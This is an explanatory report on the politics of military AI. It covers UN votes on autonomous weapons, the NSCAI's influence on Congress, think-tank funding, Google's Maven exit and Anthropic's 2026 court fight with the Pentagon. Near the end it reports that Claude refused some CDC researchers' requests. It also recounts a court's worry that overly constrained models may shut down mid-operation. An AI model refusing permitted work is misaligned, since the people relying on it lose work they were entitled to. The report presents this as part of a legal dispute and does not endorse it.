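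The experts also agreed for the first time to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. This is fairly close to the Pentagon's 2012 definition. Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds the experts' description less settled than it looks. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final version requires only that the parts be capable of "operating together". Sari thinks this could cover networked sensors that may contribute to an attack, so armies might have to put them through legal weapons reviews. The chair insisted that the new wording means the same as the old.

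Supporters had meanwhile gone to the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority. In November 2023 its disarmament committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents, and China and Israel were among those abstaining. The committee voted 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. In 2025 it voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the same group's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In October 2026 the resolution got 163 votes in favour.

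Small changes in these totals mean very little. Support rose from 161 to 166 when the full Assembly voted in 2024. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the increase to added yes votes from five countries, including Botswana and Grenada.

The requests became firmer, though. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect opinions for a report. The next one arranged talks in New York that were open to every state, and the 2025 resolution called on the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, described the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate. The campaign kept its majority while asking for more, which is a better sign of progress than the vote totals. But none of these votes obliged a country to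 give up a weapon, and only about 100 countries backed binding rules when the subject returned to Geneva that November.

### The November conference

The convention holds a review conference every five years, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open formal negotiations. The ICRC renewed its own appeal during the week in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), whose full title includes the phrase "meaningful human control".

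The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, with members agreeing to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and blames Russia in particular for weakening the result.

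The expert group can now draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, complained of a "watered-down mandate".

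Nakamitsu has a point, since the members had never before agreed to write any instrument, and a draft with a deadline is harder to ignore than another round of discussion. But the countries that objected to one verb in 2026 will still have a veto in 2028, after two more years in which to buy the weapons.

### Weapons programmes and the way round a veto

The campaign has had much less effect on what armies buy. In early 2019 the US Army advertised for help with ATLAS, software to find and aim at targets for the crews of armoured vehicles. After press reports about AI-powered killing machines, the Army added a paragraph to the advertisement promising to follow Directive 3000.09 and went on with the project. This was easy because the directive already allowed what the Army wanted to do.

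No major military power is known to have cancelled an autonomous weapon in response to the campaign. Companies and officers have strong reasons to continue, above all the war in Ukraine, and the buyers seldom deal with the diplomats in Geneva. The scientists who opposed missile defence in 1969 could appeal to the Senate, which had the power to refuse funding, whereas this campaign has spent most of its effort on foreign ministries, which don't buy weapons.

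Supporters of a treaty could still negotiate one outside the convention, without the countries that block it. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, with Human Rights Watch among the leaders. When the consensus talks in Geneva produced only weak limits, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it, but many other countries destroyed their stocks and the trade in mines shrank.

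The landmine treaty is a less encouraging precedent than it used to be. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. For these countries, joining a ban on autonomous weapons would mean giving up drones that can fly through jamming while Russia kept its own. Many of the governments that vote for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons have no such neighbour and no plans to build the weapons, so they could easily sign a ban, but their signatures would remove few weapons from use.

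## Advisory boards, think tanks and the purchase of military AI

While the campaigners against autonomous weapons lobbied diplomats, other outsiders advised the people who write American defence laws and budgets. Most of these advisers wanted the Pentagon to buy more AI and buy it faster, and Congress took up many of their proposals within a year or two.

The best placed outside experts sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in August 2018. The defense and commerce secretaries and the leaders of six congressional committees chose its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice-chairman. According to a membership list from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the members also included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, Safra Catz,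 the chief executive of Oracle, and senior AI managers from Google and Microsoft. The rest were mostly venture capitalists, former officials and heads of research institutes.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing, which large AI systems need. In December 2022, about a year after the Commission closed, the Pentagon chose all four to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. The award shows how much they could gain if the Pentagon took the Commission's general advice. It isn't evidence that their seats on the Commission helped them, because they were the obvious American candidates anyway.

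### From draft clauses to law

The commissioners based their argument mainly on China's progress and the speed of machines. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House committees that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They said human operators would be unable to keep up with drone swarms, missile raids or AI-enabled cyberattacks, so defending against them without AI would be "an invitation to disaster". They concluded that the armed forces had to be ready to use AI widely by 2025.

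To get there, the Commission wanted the Pentagon to build shared computing and data systems, speed up its purchasing and give up older weapons that were unsuited to AI. It also wanted the Pentagon to raise its spending on AI research from about $1.5 billion a year to $8 billion by 2025, according to Marine Corps Times (2021). NSCAI's *Winning the Technology Competition* recommended doubling the government's civilian AI research budget every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, close to federal spending on biomedical research. The Commission also proposed a technology council under the vice president, an academy to train digital staff for the government, and a reserve corps of civilian experts.

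*U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (The Batch, 2021) reported that critics replied that this programme could start an arms race. The commissioners accepted that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could make wars escalate by accident, but they opposed a global ban and thought the Pentagon's existing weapons reviews were good enough. They proposed talks with rivals, international standards and a public statement that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, none of which would have slowed purchases.

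The Commission started sending proposals to Congress long before it finished its work. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published that March, included a funding table and ready-made legislative language. Some of the legislators who received it had helped appoint the Commission. The act for fiscal year 2021 contained 19 of the Commission's recommendations, according to its former spokesperson, Tara Rigler. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that the Commission claimed slightly more.

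After the NSCAI published its final report in March 2021, its commissioners spent six months trying to get more of their proposals into the next defense authorization act, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247* records that the act required reports and briefings on the commission's recommendations for the Pentagon, including the money spent on each one. Think tanks can rarely get Congress to require progress reports on their papers.

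The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which included four sitting members of Congress, did at least as well by similar means, getting 25 of its 52 legislative proposals (48%) into the 2021 act. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2020) put the usual share at about 31% for commissions that Congress had not set up in response to a disaster. The AI Commission's 19 can't be converted to a comparable percentage without a count of the separate proposals it had made by then.

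The count also gives equal weight to small and large changes. One of the 19 concerned testing recruits for computational thinking. The act also made the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the deputy secretary, which gave its director much better access to the person who settles disputes over money. Congress was less receptive to the expensive proposals. Civilian AI research needed $16 billion in 2025 to reach $32 billion in 2026 by annual doubling. It got about $3.3 billion, roughly a fifth of that, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

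The Commission easily passes the tests of timing and documents, since its clauses came first and Congress used them. It is harder to say how military purchasing would have differed without it. Pentagon leaders already wanted more AI and had opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018, two months before Congress created the Commission. The Commission probably changed who was in charge and how soon things happened more than the direction of purchasing.

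### The chairman's investments and EPIC's lawsuit

While Schmidt chaired the Commission, he and entities linked to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies, CNBC reported in October 2022. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, called the arrangement "technically legal" but "not the right thing to do", according to the Denver Gazette.

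Some of the companies sold to the military. Schmidt headed the list of investors in Rebellion Defense, a start-up founded in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, points to Duality Technologies, an encryption company that his venture fund had backed. Duality won a $14.5 million contract from the Pentagon's research agency while he was chairman. The Commission did not award contracts, so the contract is weak evidence that his position helped the company. But it did argue for a larger market, and his investments would gain from one.

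Schmidt's spokesperson told WIRED that Schmidt was appointed for his expertise in technology. Eric Horvitz, the commissioner from Microsoft, said he found all his colleagues "deeply committed to the mission", according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021). VentureBeat reported that Horvitz and Google's Andrew Moore abstained on two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest.

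This defence has some merit. Few people outside the big companies had built large AI systems in 2018, and Congress wanted members who had. But abstaining on two chapters does not address the main conclusion, that the government should spend far more on AI. All four companies stood to gain from that. The commissioners may well have believed it, since people who have spent their careers on a technology usually think it important. A commission with fewer such people might have given more attention to what could go wrong with the purchases.

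Outsiders could hardly check what the Commission was doing in its first year. It met in private and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC, a privacy group, asked for the records and for access to the meetings, and sued in September 2019 when it got neither. In December Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Commission was a government agency and had to release existing records on request. The Commission argued that it could not also be an advisory committee, which has to meet in public. McFadden, of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected this argument in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), and the Commission had to open its meetings from then on.

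The case ended in a settlement in July 2021, after the Commission had released thousands of pages, including emails from the company executives and notes of working groups, according to EPIC (2021). The government withheld all of Schmidt's financial disclosure form, as EPIC complained in a later article. The form ran to 38 pages, far longer than his colleagues' forms.

Open meetings did not change the advice very much. EPIC used its chance to comment to ask for binding limits on the government's use of AI. The final report recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force to consider legal restrictions, but proposed no limits for Congress to enact.

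EPIC's victory also came shortly before the Commission's mandate ran out in October 2021. Schmidt, Work and the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, then carried on through a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt chairs it and is its main funder, and it belongs to his family's foundation, according to Fortune (2025). It gives the government much the same kind of advice as the Commission did, and its Washington conference attracts officials and AI companies. Because it is private, it has no duty to open its meetings or release its emails.

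### Who pays for the research

Think tanks have weaker disclosure rules than a federal commission, and many take money from weapons companies. The most detailed figures on this funding come from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it calls an overly militarised foreign policy and so has an interest in finding such money. Its estimates are cautious, though, because most think tanks publish donations only in ranges and its tracker uses the bottom of each range.

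Between 2019 and 2023, large Pentagon contractors gave the 50 leading American think tanks at least $34.7 million, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*. The institute's update, in *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), covers 75 think tanks, about 40% of which name no donors.

| Money from | 2019–2023, 50 think tanks | 2024, 75 think tanks |
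|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contractors | $34.7 million | over $7 million |
| Foreign governments | over $110 million | over $25 million |
| US government | $1.49 billion, of which $1.4 billion to RAND | not stated |
| Largest recipients of contractor money | Atlantic Council $10.2 million, Center for a New American Security $6.6 million, CSIS $4.1 million | Atlantic Council $2.53 million, Center for a New American Security $1.42 million, Aspen Institute $625,000 |

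Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout, who built the tracker, admit that its data doesn't show that money caused anyone to write anything. A company may give to people who already agree with it. They still see a pattern in the debate over Golden Dome. In Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, they write that a CSIS expert on missile defence called the system "absolutely overdue", and that five companies eligible to work on it each gave CSIS at least $250,000. The five gifts total at least $1.25 million, which seems inconsistent with a ranking for 2024 that puts the Aspen Institute third with half as much. The gifts may belong to a later year.

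A few leaked emails provide better evidence. In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid the Center for a New American Security $250,000 for a private report on an export-control agreement that made it harder to buy armed drones. Michèle Flournoy, then head of the think tank, sent the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The think tank later published its own report, which argued that American reluctance to sell drones was sending buyers to China. In August 2020 Washington announced plans to sell armed drones to the Emirates. The Emirates had agreed to establish relations with Israel that same month, which probably explains the sale better than the report does.

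Money may influence which subjects people study. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who study nuclear policy, looked at 45 think tanks, and all of them acknowledged receiving money from nuclear weapons contractors or from governments with an interest in keeping the weapons deployed. They also interviewed dozens of current and former staff and grant managers, some of whom described censoring themselves. One grant manager said that a recipient who was "very disloyal" might not get another grant. These interviews can't show how common self-censorship is, but people seldom volunteer that they have censored their own research.

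The institutes' answers on donor influence vary. New America told the Quincy researchers that donors do not direct or influence its work. The Heritage Foundation says it has stopped taking money from the defence industry, to avoid "even the perception of influence". RAND refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the Pentagon. Barry Pavel, then at the Atlantic Council, said corporate and government partners could comment on drafts and that the authors received their comments. In one case, an author accepted some small changes from the Emirati ambassador but kept her main argument.

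Members of Congress often don't know about this money when they listen to a witness. The House asks witnesses to declare conflicts of interest on a form, but many ignore it, and the Senate doesn't ask. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute did fill in the House form when he testified on Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy swarms of autonomous drones. He listed funding from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics, which all had a stake in the programme.

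### Foundations that worry about AI

Much of the research that warns about AI in nuclear command also depends on a few donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on reducing catastrophic risks, paid for a technical primer by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank with close links to the technology industry. The primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), acknowledges Longview's "generous funding" but does not give the amount. Its reviewers included the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, and employees of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon.

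Longview's influence is easier to see in the primer's existence, and in the April 2025 workshop held to discuss it, than in the primer's content. Mishra and Reiner expect nuclear command systems to use more AI over time and describe what specialised tools already do there. They deliberately left out superhuman AI, the main concern of their best-known reviewer. The Future of Life Institute's influence is likewise easier to see in the existence of the Federation of American Scientists' workshop than in its content.

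Foundations also fund policy staff. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, helped to create the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022. Horizon paid the salaries of technology fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would persuade Congress to focus on AI's long-term dangers instead of rules that would restrict AI companies now.

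A foundation doesn't sell missiles or cloud computing, so it has less to gain financially from what a think tank concludes. But it can still fund ten researchers to study one danger and none to study another. If a grant manager can punish a think tank for criticising a weapon, a foundation can punish one for finding that the risks of AI are exaggerated. The Quincy Institute's tracker covers only funding from governments and Pentagon contractors, so readers can't use it to check whether foundations do this. Its builders say they lacked the resources to follow other donors.

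### Rules for the buyers

Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of business people and academics that advises the defense secretary. In 2018, when Google employees were protesting the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon asked the board for ethical principles on AI. The board consulted widely and agreed on five principles in October 2019.

Under the first principle, people must use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for what AI systems do. Under the second, the Pentagon should avoid unintended bias that could harm people. Systems should also be traceable, so that technical staff can examine their data, design and methods. They should be reliable, with a defined use for which they have been tested. Finally, they should be governable. The board wanted every system to have a human or automatic way to shut it off if it started to escalate a conflict or do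 something else nobody had intended.

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted all five of the board's principles in February 2020, with small changes. The Pentagon promised to "minimize" bias where the board had written "avoid", and it dropped the board's reference to escalation. The rest of the wording is so close that it clearly came from the board. But the Pentagon had asked for the principles, and they did not forbid it to buy anything. They may even have made buying easier, because officials could show nervous engineers and legislators that the department had rules.

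The principles have a much smaller place in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy. Its main theme is speed, and Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI. The passage on "responsible AI" is mostly about removing ideological "tuning" and suppliers' restrictions from the models the military uses. The board's concerns about traceability and shutting systems off do not shape it.

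Congress had given the principles some legal support a month earlier. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 has nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of which aim to speed up adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). But section 1533 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and write a framework for developing and buying AI. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with the department's ethical principles (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The principles remain the department's own, so a defense secretary who disliked them could try to rewrite them.

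In June 2023 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, although it was already running hundreds of AI projects. Purchasing rules written for equipment such as tanks are hard to apply to AI, because the supplier may own the data needed to retrain a model, and an update can change how the model behaves after the military has accepted it. The auditors looked at how private companies handle such problems and recommended that the Pentagon and each of the military departments write their own guidance.

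The Pentagon agreed with every one of the auditors' recommendations, but agreeing committed it to little, since the auditors cannot withhold money or stop a purchase. Two and a half years later, Congress still had to order a framework for assessing the AI that the Pentagon buys. The auditors had no stake in the sales and had better access than most outsiders, yet Schmidt's Commission had got its clauses into law within months. The auditors mostly proposed extra work for officials, which gave legislators less to announce than the Commission's new proposals had.

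The Pentagon has also shrunk the office that oversees its weapons testing. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support. He said that much of its work duplicated that of others and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

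The services run their own tests, and an extra reviewer can delay a weapon. But an officer whose promotion depends on delivering a drone on time has a reason not to report that it attacks the wrong vehicles. Congress gave the testers a little protection in the 2026 act, which bars the defense secretary from eliminating certain cyber teams that support operational tests unless he first sends Congress a certification.

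The Pentagon's next budget request would cut its test office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee nevertheless proposed giving the office more work. The committee's draft of the next defence act would require the office to apply Directive 3000.09's demand for realistic testing to both autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, so the office would have many more systems to test with less money. Field (2026) compared the House and Senate bills in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* and found that the House was more interested in helping industry, while the Senate added provisions on testing.

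## Two disputes over AI companies' military contracts

A supplier can refuse to sell AI to the military, while the auditors and advisers who wrote rules for buying it had no power to stop a purchase. Google stopped working on a drone video project after its employees protested in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude language models for two purposes. In both cases the Pentagon found other suppliers.

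### Google and the drone video

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. That April Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary and later vice-chairman of the AI Commission, set up a team to automate some of this work, an effort that became Project Maven. People labelled many images, and a neural network learned from these images to recognise 38 kinds of object, such as vehicles and people. It then marked such objects in new video, and an analyst decided whether they mattered. By the end of the year the military was using the software against Islamic State.

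Google worked on Maven as a subcontractor, supplying image-recognition software and advice on how to use it. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported this in March 2018. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only". This was true of the software itself, but an analyst who used it to find a truck in a war zone could pass on the location for an airstrike.

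In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They argued that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon made the project no less risky for Google, which depended on the trust of billions of users. This was a good argument for protecting Google's reputation, but the employees did not explain how Google's departure would change what the drones did.

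In May, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Noel Sharkey co-founded, published an open letter supporting the employees. More than a thousand academics eventually signed it. They warned that once the military trusted software to find objects, it might let the software choose targets without a person checking. They also objected to American drone strikes away from recognised battlefields. They asked Google to leave Maven, promise not to build autonomous weapons and support a treaty against them.

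On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. The employees probably deserve most of the credit. They protested before the academics did, and about a dozen of them had resigned. The academics could embarrass Google, but the employees could leave it short of engineers, because its rivals would gladly have hired them.

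Pichai published AI principles a week later. Under them, Google would not build AI for weapons or other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. This was much less than the employees had asked for. It wasn't clear that the principles ruled out Maven, because the main purpose of image-recognition software is to recognise images rather than to injure people.

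The principles did limit Google's military business at first. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would comply with the principles.

### What happened to Maven and the pledge

The Pentagon continued with Maven. The Intercept, an investigative news site, reported in March 2019 that another company would take over Google's part and use Google's ordinary cloud computers for some of the work. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later became the best-known contractor. Its Maven Smart System combines drone video with satellite images, radar and other data. In February 2024 a Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That May the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later raised the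 limit to almost $1.3 billion.

Google's withdrawal may have delayed Maven by some months, but the armed forces got a much more capable system from other suppliers. The academics were partly right about where the project was going. It began by sorting video and within six years was helping to select targets, although officials said people still made the decisions.

Google dropped its pledge on weapons on 4 February 2025, when it deleted the list of AI uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, defended the change by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The new principles still mentioned human oversight and international law.

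No contract or law required Google to keep the pledge, and its employees had lost much of their influence. In April 2024 the company had fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers language models to the whole department, starting with Google's Gemini.

### What Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had also wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, and its dispute with Anthropic began in those negotiations. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.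 Its terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

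Amodei objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be very serious. He said he based this on his knowledge of how the models behaved and where they failed, and that he wasn't questioning the military's expertise in running operations. Greater reliability might eventually remove this objection.

His case about surveillance depended less on reliability. Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but Anthropic also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. A rule that allowed every lawful use would allow those too. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose, so a more reliable model alone would probably not have settled the dispute.

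In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from defence contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without its limits on use. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that Claude is essential to it.

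Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

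### The argument over a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He argued partly on democratic grounds that voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts enforce them, while nobody elected Amodei. On this view, Congress can change the surveillance laws if they are out of date, and a company that dislikes the result can argue for a different law like anyone else.

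The Pentagon also denied that it wanted either of the uses Anthropic had refused. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". From the Pentagon's point of view, then, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, because a supplier that could forbid two uses this year might forbid more next year, and other suppliers might make their own demands.

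A phrase like "lethal autonomous warfare" is also hard to apply in practice, because someone has to interpret it when a case is unclear. If a swarm of drones is approaching a base and the software that assigns guns to targets runs on Claude, the commander can't wait while lawyers work out whether the phrase applies. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

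Michael also described an incident in which an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made the Pentagon worry that Anthropic might make its software stop working. The Pentagon could keep an old version that it trusted, but then it would fall behind, and Anthropic would control the training of each new version.

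The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, supported the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought that a supplier of essential AI created uncertainty in operations if it kept control over lawful uses.

Anthropic replied that it had no veto, because its limits were promises in a contract that it had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what military users typed, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. If an officer broke the terms, Anthropic could only complain or go to court afterwards. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested every new version before approving it. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation in question, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

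The Pentagon is right that a commander should not have to call a company during an attack. But it could easily have avoided this by buying from another company. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. His case for doing more than switching vendors depends on the danger that Claude might fail through other contractors' products, or that Anthropic might secretly alter it, and there was very little evidence for secret tampering. By the summer, the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

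Its lawyers argued instead that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. That argument supports Anthropic's claim about weapons. If testing can't show that a model will keep working in battle, it can hardly show that the model will choose the right targets. The same problem would arise with any other company's model, whatever the contract allowed.

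The demand for "all lawful uses" also seems less modest given that Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review and a defense secretary can rewrite it. A clause in Anthropic's contract would have stayed in force even if the directive changed. That made the clause valuable to people worried about autonomous weapons and gave the Pentagon a good reason to object.

### One dispute, two rulings

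Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier, but they define the risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
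| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | Mainly because Anthropic criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Judge Lin suspended the measures in March and struck them down in August. She held that the first law was aimed at covert attacks and did not apply to a company that openly argued about contract terms. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the same time. The department's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who had not written one. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

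She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech without first giving it a chance to respond. In his post, Hegseth complained about "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had increased. Government lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose a different supplier.

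The appeals court in Washington upheld the narrower exclusion under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" did not require a bad motive. He thought Anthropic met the definition by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

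The two courts also disagreed about an incident in which Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court treated the refusals as evidence that the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. By her account, the incident is weak evidence about the military version, which has different safeguards.

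Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" took its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and so required deceptive and subversive acts. Katsas's reading covers a lot of ordinary business, though he has a point that Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older law has "adversary". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send unprotected staff into a war zone, or a cloud provider by threatening to cut off a customer that hadn't paid.

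Amodei refused in a public statement, so it is hard to tell whether the Pentagon acted because of the refusal or the criticism. The timing gives the appeals court some support, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before that statement and made it depend on the contract term. But newspapers had been covering the argument for weeks by then. The government had also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If that was the real worry, accepting the term would not have removed it.

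Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon work for refusing the clause even if Amodei had said nothing in public. But Trump also extended the ban to agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth told contractors to cut every tie with the company. Those measures are much harder to explain by the clause and look much more like punishment.

### Fifteen briefs for Anthropic

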